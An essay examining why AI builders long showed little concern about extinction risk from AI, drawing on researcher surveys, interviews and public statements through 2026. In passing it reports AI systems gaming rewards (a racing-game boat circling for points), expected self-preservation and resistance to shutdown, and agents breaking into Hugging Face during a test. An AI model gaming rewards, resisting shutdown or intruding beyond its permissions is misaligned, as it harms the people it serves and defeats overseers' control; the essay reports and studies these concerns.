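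Some builders have argued that people have often wrongly predicted disaster from new technology, so they are probably wrong about AI too.

Shermer's figure of zero is less informative than it looks, because if a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be around to count it. Anyone alive to calculate the success rate would get zero, whether the world was safe or very dangerous. Warnings of smaller disasters have a better record, and Russell mentions Chernobyl and Fukushima.

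Who gives the warning also matters. Russell lists Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, among those who raised concerns about AI, and thinks it implausible that they did so out of ignorance. Ng concedes that current fears are more intense than earlier ones and have "buy-in from prominent scientists".

Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg added that people who warn about AI overlook its benefits, such as fewer car accidents. Russell answers that nuclear safety engineers are not against electricity, and that an accident can destroy a technology's benefits. In the two decades from 1991, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before the Chernobyl accident.

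Past panics are a sensible reason to be somewhat doubtful of any new alarm at first. But they are little help in judging whether a particular alarm is false, because that depends on the technology.

### What less famous researchers said in 2022

Most of the people quoted so far are prominent. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, put the case for worry to 97 AI researchers in video interviews in February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. According to *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021, and others recommended the remaining five. Gates cold-emailed the researchers and paid them, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. The first email didn't mention risks from advanced AI. Many of the researchers were young, and 38 were PhD students.

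After some general questions, Gates (2022) took each researcher through the argument one step at a time, asked for a reaction, and often argued back. The steps were as follows.

| Step | Accepted at some point | Common reasons for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to do a job such as a chief executive's will arrive eventually | 73 of 97 | current progress doesn't point that way |
| Highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous | 55 of 97 | normal development or testing will solve it; people have alignment problems too |
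| Such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and this is dangerous | 55 of 97 | designers won't build them that way; people or other AI systems will oversee them |

Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* that among interviewees who expected advanced AI, 32% thought it would come within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some people gave more than one answer. Builders therefore seem to have been unworried more often because they thought advanced AI was far off than because they thought it was impossible.

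The interviewees gave much the same reasons for not worrying as the famous sceptics. "Designers won't build them that way" is LeCun's second safeguard, and oversight by other AI is close to his fifth. Seventeen people said they worried more about misuse of AI than about misaligned systems. Eleven thought AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks, and Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews.

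More than half of the specialists in computing, language, computer vision and theory never accepted the second step, compared with 30% in reinforcement learning. Researchers in that field train systems by rewarding them, so they may have seen more rewards go wrong. Gates gives the example of designers who rewarded a boat in a racing game for points. The boat found a corner of the course where it could circle forever collecting them instead of racing. But none of the five groups had more than 19 people, and computing, the most sceptical, had only 6.

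The numbers in the table are less reliable than they look. Of the people asked about the second step, 58 called the argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 took both sides in a single conversation. One person sorted most of the answers, and nobody checked the sorting thoroughly. Gates recalled in June 2022 that researchers had been much less willing to accept the third step than the second, yet the later count was 55 for each.

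Because Gates argued back, the interviews are a poor measure of what researchers thought beforehand, but they do show how settled those views were. Five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. Gates also found that most interviewees had never thought about AI fifty years ahead. Before the interviews, many of them seem to have had no considered reason for not worrying.

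### Which reasons have lasted

The claim that human-level AI is centuries away has weakened most, since the median researcher now expects it within about 16 years. Doubts about present methods have weakened too, but whether LeCun's version is right remains unsettled. The simple form of the off-switch argument has serious problems. The better form, that people will find and fix faults in time, now depends on how good their monitoring is.

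Khlaaf and Xing's objection is a valid reply to anyone who claims to know that AI will kill everyone, but it would be weaker if robots or automated laboratories became common. LeCun and Pinker are also right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a desire for power, though Russell's argument doesn't assume that it does.

Two of the arguments were never really empirical. One is about how much a certain harm today should count against an uncertain catastrophe later, which is partly a question of values and can't be settled by building new models. The other, the argument from past panics, depends on whether AI is more like elevators or nuclear reactors, and we can't learn that from the history of elevators.

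## What explains the low level of concern among builders?

An AI researcher may give a reason for not worrying, such as that human-level AI is a century away. A critic may answer that she believes this because her salary depends on it. Even if the critic is right about the cause of her belief, that doesn't make it false. People can still check it against the evidence on timing.

The cause of a belief affects how much other people can learn from it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. If builders would be calm whether or not AI was dangerous, their calm is no evidence of safety, and the public has to judge their reasons instead. The same is true of people who would be alarmed either way.

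Each side of the debate attributes the other's views to psychology or culture. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the arguments of speakers on AI risk, counts six who blame delays in AI safety on complacency, self-censorship or denial. Two others attribute public fear of AI to fiction and culture, and one attributes it to male status anxiety.

Researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is 5% to 10%, which is not low. The puzzle is why researchers who give such figures rarely name extinction as their biggest worry and, for many years, hardly discussed it in public. Fear of ridicule might explain why a worried researcher kept quiet, but not why another put the risk at zero.

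### Hype, ridicule and careers

David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, used to assume that AI researchers had good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years among them, he wrote in 2023 that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, so researchers had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside AI research raised the worry again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and the worry as science fiction, though in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments.

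In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger describes arriving in Montreal as a master's student in 2013. He expected the experts to have good answers about the risk, to be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have thought about the risk at all. Most had not thought about it, but a few welcomed replacement. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. Yoshua Bengio, then one of his supervisors, said that such concerns came from people reading too much science fiction. An email argument in their research group ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

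Krueger testified to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that extinction was a "taboo topic" for most of his time in AI research, and that researchers feared talking about it would hurt their careers (*Evidence*, 2026).

The history fits his account fairly well. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* describes researchers in the 1970s who could not get a computer to understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does. They reached dead ends and began to work only on vision, or only on robots. Michie's poll, which found a surprising level of concern, dates from just before the British funding cuts, and the long silence came after them. But Brooks wrote in about 2018 that human-level intelligence was the goal that drew most researchers into AI for its first sixty years. Both accounts can be true, since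 a student who enters the field to build a thinking machine may then spend thirty years on a narrower problem, such as getting computers to recognize objects.

If bad memories of hype were the main cause, people who joined during the boom should have been freer to speculate. But many of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 were young, and most of them had never thought about AI fifty years ahead either. Older colleagues may have passed on their habits, or it may be that few people in any profession think that far ahead. Krueger's evidence also comes mainly from his memories of his own circle, and he lost most of the arguments at the time.

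Stigma explains why researchers kept quiet about the risk better than it explains why they gave low estimates of it. A researcher who fears ridicule at work can still type 10% into an anonymous questionnaire. Krueger says his colleagues had only recently stopped mocking him openly by 2016, yet the median respondent to that year's AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

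*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes how silence about a topic can sustain itself. A young researcher may avoid a topic she considers important because she thinks her colleagues don't value it and reviewers will reject her papers. If many people do this, they all seem less interested than they are. The team asked 327 active researchers in natural language processing for their opinions and to guess how many others would agree. A narrow majority thought that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority. Respondents misjudged each other on a wide range of issues, such as how many colleagues believed that larger versions of existing methods would solve the important problems. The respondents were only about 5% of those eligible, and many probably heard of the survey through Twitter, so the exact shares are uncertain.

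### Do researchers know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) tested Krueger's claim that researchers don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those he emailed had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. He also invited about 100 PhD students, 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% worked in AI safety.

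Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". He then asked how far they agreed with nine statements he had drawn from objections raised in 42 of Gates's interviews. Each respondent then read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Field also asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

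The table shows six of the nine statements, with the share who agreed before reading a passage and each group's average score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
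| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off and that others overstated the risks. They also wanted AGI sooner and knew less about AI safety. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

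These are clusters of correlated answers, not two separate camps. Since 43% called the risks overstated and 77% wanted researchers to be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they thought the risk was 2% but kept reading that it was 50%.

In Field's detailed results, 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. For "alignment", 47% knew the term well or fairly well, and 33% had at most heard of it. Field writes in his summary that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew the term well or fairly well.

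Experts can be familiar with an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them didn't know the term. Many experts were also unfamiliar with machine-learning terms. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the standard method of choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training examples.

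Still, people who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't. People who knew instrumental convergence were also less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

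Safety researchers may explain part of the gap over the off switch. All nine of their average scores are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. If so, their average of 1.29 means that none of them agreed that people can always turn AI off. If 20 to 26 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight", the 15% of them who agreed were three or four people. Leaving out the seven safety researchers, assuming they all knew the term, would raise the 15% to between 21% and 23%. That is still well below 41%, but the remaining difference comes from only a few people.

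Field thinks scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about how it could go wrong than people who think the subject is silly. Some people may also have worried friends who influence both what they read and what they believe.

Randomly assigning the passages could have helped to separate these explanations. If reading causes concern, the three warnings should have raised it more than the news article did. Field found slightly more concern afterwards but no statistically significant effect. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and people learn little from a few minutes with an extract. After Gates's much longer conversations, about half of the interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. So contact with the arguments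 can probably change minds, but this doesn't show that most researchers were calm because they lacked it.

The AI Impacts survey counts against the idea that people thought extinction very unlikely because they didn't know the arguments. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, when it should have been clearly lower if that idea were right. Not having encountered the arguments is a more convincing explanation of why researchers who gave 5% didn't do anything about it.

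### Technical habits and killer robots

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) similarly suggests that researchers may regard the effects of AI on society as outside their profession, and so concentrate on what the systems can do without forming an opinion on the risks. Krueger often told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say "That's cool" and tell him about their own work. When he asked if they worried too, they said not really, and that they mostly thought about their research area. *Diary of a Doomer* compares this politeness to the way people treat a member of a cult.

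Some of the low concern may come from how builders reason rather than from indifference. Field quotes AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineers, who reason from problems they can see in existing systems, and philosophers, who are willing to reason about very advanced systems without knowing the details. Several of Field's respondents objected to extrapolation in the passages they had read. One said that extrapolating the shrinking of transistors in the same way would predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than any atom.

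Distrust of such arguments is one cause of builders' low concern, and a defensible reason for it. Engineers have learned to rely on tests because many plausible theories fail them. But this habit is less suited to a danger that might do irreversible harm the first time it appears, because nobody would have a chance to learn from the failure.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers the risk very high, suggests another explanation in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021): sensational news stories have given researchers "Terminator-aversion", so that any mention of AI risk reminds them of killer robots in films. One of Field's respondents did say the top misconception was that AGI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies".

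Russell had written a textbook and spoke about the danger at a major AI conference in 2013, so his warning should have been harder to dismiss than those from outsiders and film fans. But Krueger recalls that colleagues in Montreal wrote him off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning methods from before machine learning took over. They seem to have treated him as an outsider too, for a different reason. Still, who gave the warning mattered somewhat. Field's respondents rated Russell's passage the most favourably of the four, and Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers.

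### Money and pride

Yampolskiy lists the argument that discussing AI risk might endanger research funding and bring on government regulation. Some developers also worry that safety work will slow them down while less careful rivals get ahead. If such interests explain the low concern, we would expect researchers in companies to worry less about AI risk than academics do.

The University College London team found no such difference in how often the two groups named existential risk as their biggest worry. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but they were less likely to agree that safety work slows progress and wastes time. The survey also seems to have included only about fourteen people from industry. Neither result rules out financial motives, because academics also need grants and many hope to work for these companies,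 so the two groups' interests may not be very different.

Some executives' statements fit the financial explanation better. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. All three had a lot to gain from public confidence in AI. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did too, and they signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so a financial interest in AI evidently doesn't determine what an executive says about it.

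Krueger thinks the leaders of deep learning dismissed the danger out of something closer to pride. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun had worked on neural networks when most researchers thought they were useless. Their approach finally began to succeed around 2012. Within two years people were asking them whether that success might be a disaster, and saying yes would have spoiled it for them.

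Pride is a plausible explanation, but if it had been decisive, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun should all have held out. Hinton and Bengio instead became two of the best-known people to warn about extinction, when they had even more success to protect, while LeCun did not join them. Someone could reply that Hinton and Bengio felt free to change their minds once their reputations were secure, but then the theory would fit whether they changed their minds or not.

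Field did find a pattern that wishful thinking would produce. Respondents who wanted people to build AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it. People who want AGI may persuade themselves that it is safe, but people who already think it is safe also have a good reason to want it. The survey results fit both explanations.

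### Is it the worry that needs explaining?

The explanations so far are based on the assumption that calm researchers have missed something, but it is just as possible that they have not. Sara Hooker, then head of the non-profit research lab Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that it was "almost a topsy-turvy world", in which people discussing AI in public treated existential risk as the dominant view. If most researchers have good reasons not to be very concerned, the minority's worry needs a special explanation instead.

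Selection is one possible explanation. Krueger believes he was the second person ever to go into AI largely because he feared it would cause human extinction. He was worried before he became an expert, as were probably many of those who have since taken up AI safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample from a single AI safety fellowship, so it isn't surprising that they hardly ever called the risks overstated. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the danger is real.

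Selection has a similar effect on other researchers. Someone who thinks AI will probably end in disaster may choose another career, so the people who build AI may be less worried than those who decided against it. Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who decided against it. Selection into safety work can't explain the 5% to 10% median among ordinary AI authors, because few of them work on safety.

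Others see the worry as a shared ideology. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has called belief in superintelligence a new religion expressed through engineering culture. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, borrows the term "wishful worries" from the historian David Brock, who uses it for "problems that it would be nice to have", as opposed to the real suffering of the present. The essay adds that many of the researchers giving these warnings are also developing AI at full speed.

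If worry spreads through a community of believers, people who know the community's vocabulary should be more worried, and Field found that they are. But his correlation is equally consistent with the others being calm because they haven't read the arguments. Neither explanation accounts easily for the AI Impacts result, because people who had hardly thought about the subject can't have learned much about it or been converted, yet they still gave 5%.

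Some researchers may have got their fear of AI from films. But if fiction can explain both their fear and, through "Terminator-aversion", the scorn of other researchers, it is hard to think of a survey answer it couldn't explain. A fear that came only from films should also fade as people think more carefully, yet respondents who had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines rated the risk about the same as others did, or somewhat higher. There is even less support for the idea that the worry is male status anxiety. Women in the AI Impacts survey gave less extreme forecasts than men, but for good outcomes as well as bad ones.

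Ng's letter *Existential Risk?* explains the alarm of 2023 as another panic, like the earlier wave in which Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings. A panic should rise and fall with the news. Ng may be right about the headlines, but researchers' answers don't look like a panic. AI Impacts' median probability for extremely bad outcomes was the same in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT came out between the last two.

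The most popular explanation of this kind is that companies promote fear as marketing. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors. Alarming claims might also persuade governments to pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

Krueger objects that AI safety existed before DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did. This shows that the companies didn't invent the worry, but they could still exploit it. A better test is whether the companies that stood to gain from the worry spread it. By late 2024, Musk was the only current head of one of the largest technology companies to have said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. Nadella and Huang had dismissed the idea, and Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed California's main AI safety bill that year, which would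 be surprising if they were trying to frighten legislators into regulating them.

Sam Altman's record is more ambiguous. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023, when OpenAI was famous and had plenty of investors, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. If he had been using fear to sell products, we might expect him to have continued once he had products to sell. A cynic could say he instead used it to attract money and talent, then dropped it when he needed customers and friendly regulators, but he may also just have changed his mind.

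Marketing could explain what a particular executive says in a particular year. It explains much less of the worry among researchers in general, because a university scientist who puts the risk at 10% in an anonymous survey isn't promoting a product.

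## When did builders begin to voice this worry in public, and how many share it?

In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, how likely it was that badly made AI would cause human extinction. Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. His answer appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that argues against building superintelligence. A few other builders said similar things before 2023, including Sam Altman in 2015. Hundreds of builders first did so together in May 2023.

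### Hinton, Bengio and the statement of May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had believed that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did. Yoshua Bengio similarly said in a TED talk, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that researchers had expected AI to take "decades or centuries" but that it might take only a few years. In 2023 he said that he had spent weeks asking people to convince him he shouldn't worry, and that nobody had. He put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%.

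Both men had mainly changed their minds about timing. I. J. Good had published the argument about self-improving machines before either became a researcher. Bengio's reversal was also less sudden than it looked. In about 2013 he attributed such concerns to science fiction, but in the 2019 Facebook argument he warned Yann LeCun that one greedy person could release a dangerous system.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The sentence lists this risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" and includes no proposal for a particular law or limit. The heads of three leading companies signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo.

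Eric Horvitz also signed. In 2009, the panel he chaired had suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. He may have become more worried since then, or he could have signed without changing his estimate, because people can think a nuclear war is unlikely and still make preventing it a priority.

The signatories disagreed widely about the odds. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind guessed that she had about a 20% chance of dying from AI before 2100. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, put the chance of "AI doom" at 70%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Paul Christiano, who developed a widely used method of training models on human feedback, estimated that within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, there was a 20% chance that most humans would die and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly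 ruin its future in some way. If Anyone Builds It quotes these figures. Quoting the most worried signatories would help its case, so the figures are probably higher than the average for the whole list.

### The statement of October 2025

The next major statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with many people who had never worked on AI, such as Prince Harry and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 sentence, but they had not signed this statement when it appeared.

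Their absence isn't surprising, because a ban on superintelligence would end the project these companies exist to pursue. A chief executive can call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority without giving anything up. A builder's signature on the 2025 statement is therefore stronger evidence of worry than one on the 2023 statement. But the total number of signatures is little use for counting worried builders, because so many signers weren't builders.

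### The staff letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. A total of 1,171 employees of companies building the most advanced AI signed it, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman did not sign, but The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* quotes him saying on the day it appeared that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

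According to the letter, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and there is "a real risk" that AI will then advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the world to be able to slow this development, but did not say it should do so yet.

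Journalists tended to leave out this distinction. The Straits Times described a call for the government to help slow the release of the most advanced models. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* said the signatories had urged the government to coordinate a global slowdown.

The letter also never mentions extinction. Some signatories came closer in their personal comments, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Others wanted time to study the effects on society, or worried about cyberattacks. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A signatory could therefore believe the chance of extinction is 50%, or believe it is near zero and that governments are slow.

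Concern about automated AI research predates the summer's incidents. In *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger describe interviews on this subject with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. They write that many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than all earlier technological revolutions did, because it could automate its own improvement.

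### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity this decade. He said executives choose phrases that sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

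Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, backed him up. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10%.

Coxon can reliably report what some of his colleagues say, but not how many of them say it. He says that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so the earnest belief he describes can't be universal even at the two companies he knew.

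The two men also gave different deadlines. One was the end of the decade, then three or four years away, and Hubinger's was 2036. The Los Angeles Times combined them when it summarized Anthropic researchers as estimating a chance of more than 10% "this decade", which is considerably more alarming than Hubinger's claim.

Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that 10% within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. In August he had told CNN it was between 10% and 20%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him telling CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". In 2024 he had put the existential threat above 50%. These answers may refer to different outcomes and periods, but they give no reason to think that Hinton became more pessimistic in 2026.

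Christiano seems to have become more worried about the near future. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In 2023 he had tied his estimates to the arrival of AI that could replace human workers, but did not say when he expected it.

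Executives also spoke out that same week. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who felt they could not safely slow down alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

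On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should deliberately slow improvements in its most advanced systems when safeguards can't keep pace. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* summarizes his reasons:

- In 2023, when others proposed slowing down, he thought it made little sense. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them.
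- Current systems provide far more evidence about what AI can do and how it fails, which makes the situation "totally different".
- One or two more years before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend them on alignment, security and testing.

He also warned that within six to twelve months, AI without enough safeguards could direct swarms of agents that take over large parts of the internet. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the "right path forward".

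Amodei was already worried about AI when he wrote the essay. He had signed the 2023 sentence, and he has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at between 10% and 25%. The essay reflects a change in his view of what to do about the risk. The change had limits in practice, since Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing new models while competing for customers, although OpenAI postponed a more powerful one.

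### Why do worried staff stay or leave?

After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and released 12. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

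Palisade warns that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon, and only one of the 12 interviewees had worked at Anthropic. An average p(doom) calculated from these interviews therefore would not reliably represent the industry. The interviews are more useful for learning how people who fear a technology explain their decision to keep working on it or to stop.

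Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk. This answers Richards and colleagues, who suspected that researchers who keep working don't really believe in the danger. But Nanda works on safety, and his reason wouldn't apply to somebody in Coxon's old job, which involves making the models more capable.

Senior people have a broader justification. In Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, Kokotajlo, who has since left OpenAI, says they see themselves as the "good side" and think things would be worse if they stopped. This could be true if a company's rivals are less careful and would quickly take its place. But at most one company can be the most careful, and staff at all of them have a reason to hold such a convenient belief. Irving rejects the excuse, saying that the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem and that any of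 them could stop on its own.

Some of those who left had lost hope of changing their company from within. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said the company became more closed and harder to influence, and that constant reorganizations made matters worse. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic shortly before Coxon did, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". Jeffrey Ladish, the former Anthropic employee in Palisade's series, left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

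Outsiders can't easily tell from these explanations who is sincere. When the interviewer brought up marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

### How many researchers want to slow down?

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The date and figures match those of the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers described earlier. Participants had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints that had not been peer-reviewed.

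According to Playtech, 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current speed. In total, 54.9% wanted to slow or pause development. "Stopping" is a little strong for the 15.7%, since the pause they chose was temporary.

The percentages fit 56 people out of 102. Even if Cybernews had drawn them at random from all AI researchers, the margin of error would be nearly ten points either way, so the true share could be below half. Playtech and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, which report the results in Romanian and French, give neither the original English wording nor a response rate, so readers can't tell how many researchers Cybernews contacted. Cybernews ran the poll a few weeks after Coxon's resignation, when worried researchers may have been especially keen to take part.

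Earlier surveys found less support for slowing down, but they asked different questions. In University College London's 2024 survey, four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should, according to Tech Brew. In AI Impacts' survey that December, only 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Opinion has probably moved towards caution since then. However, Cybernews asked only about the most advanced systems, and a researcher who welcomes AI progress in medicine might still want to slow those systems down.

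The same poll gives little sign that more researchers now expect a catastrophe. Just over four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more, Alliancy reports. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51% put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. When Cybernews asked what the biggest danger of the next ten years would be, 37.9% chose people misusing AI, 28.2% chose its effects on the economy and institutions, and 20.4% chose misaligned systems. Many of those who want to slow down must therefore have had some other danger in mind.

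### Who remains unconvinced?

LeCun, who has since founded AMI Labs, is still the best-known sceptic among builders. Scribner reports that he calls any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess, but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That still allows some chance of doom, since someone who puts the chance of nuclear holocaust this century at 5% could agree with him and put the chance of doom from AI at 0.5%.

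Andrew Ng and Mark Zuckerberg have also publicly expressed scepticism, but their best-known statements date from 2024 or earlier. At Zuckerberg's company, however, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter and said AI was progressing at a rate society "might not be ready for".

In late 2025 Gizmodo listed two other technology leaders as doubters. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, had compared the excitement about artificial general intelligence to "hypnosis". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, had called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". But Suleyman's remark is ambiguous, because someone terrified of superintelligence might also call pursuing it absurd.

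Other critics object to the evidence for extinction risk but accept that AI is dangerous in other ways. Heidy Khlaaf wants claims about extinction to be falsifiable, but she also warns in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* that using today's unreliable models to run nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures.

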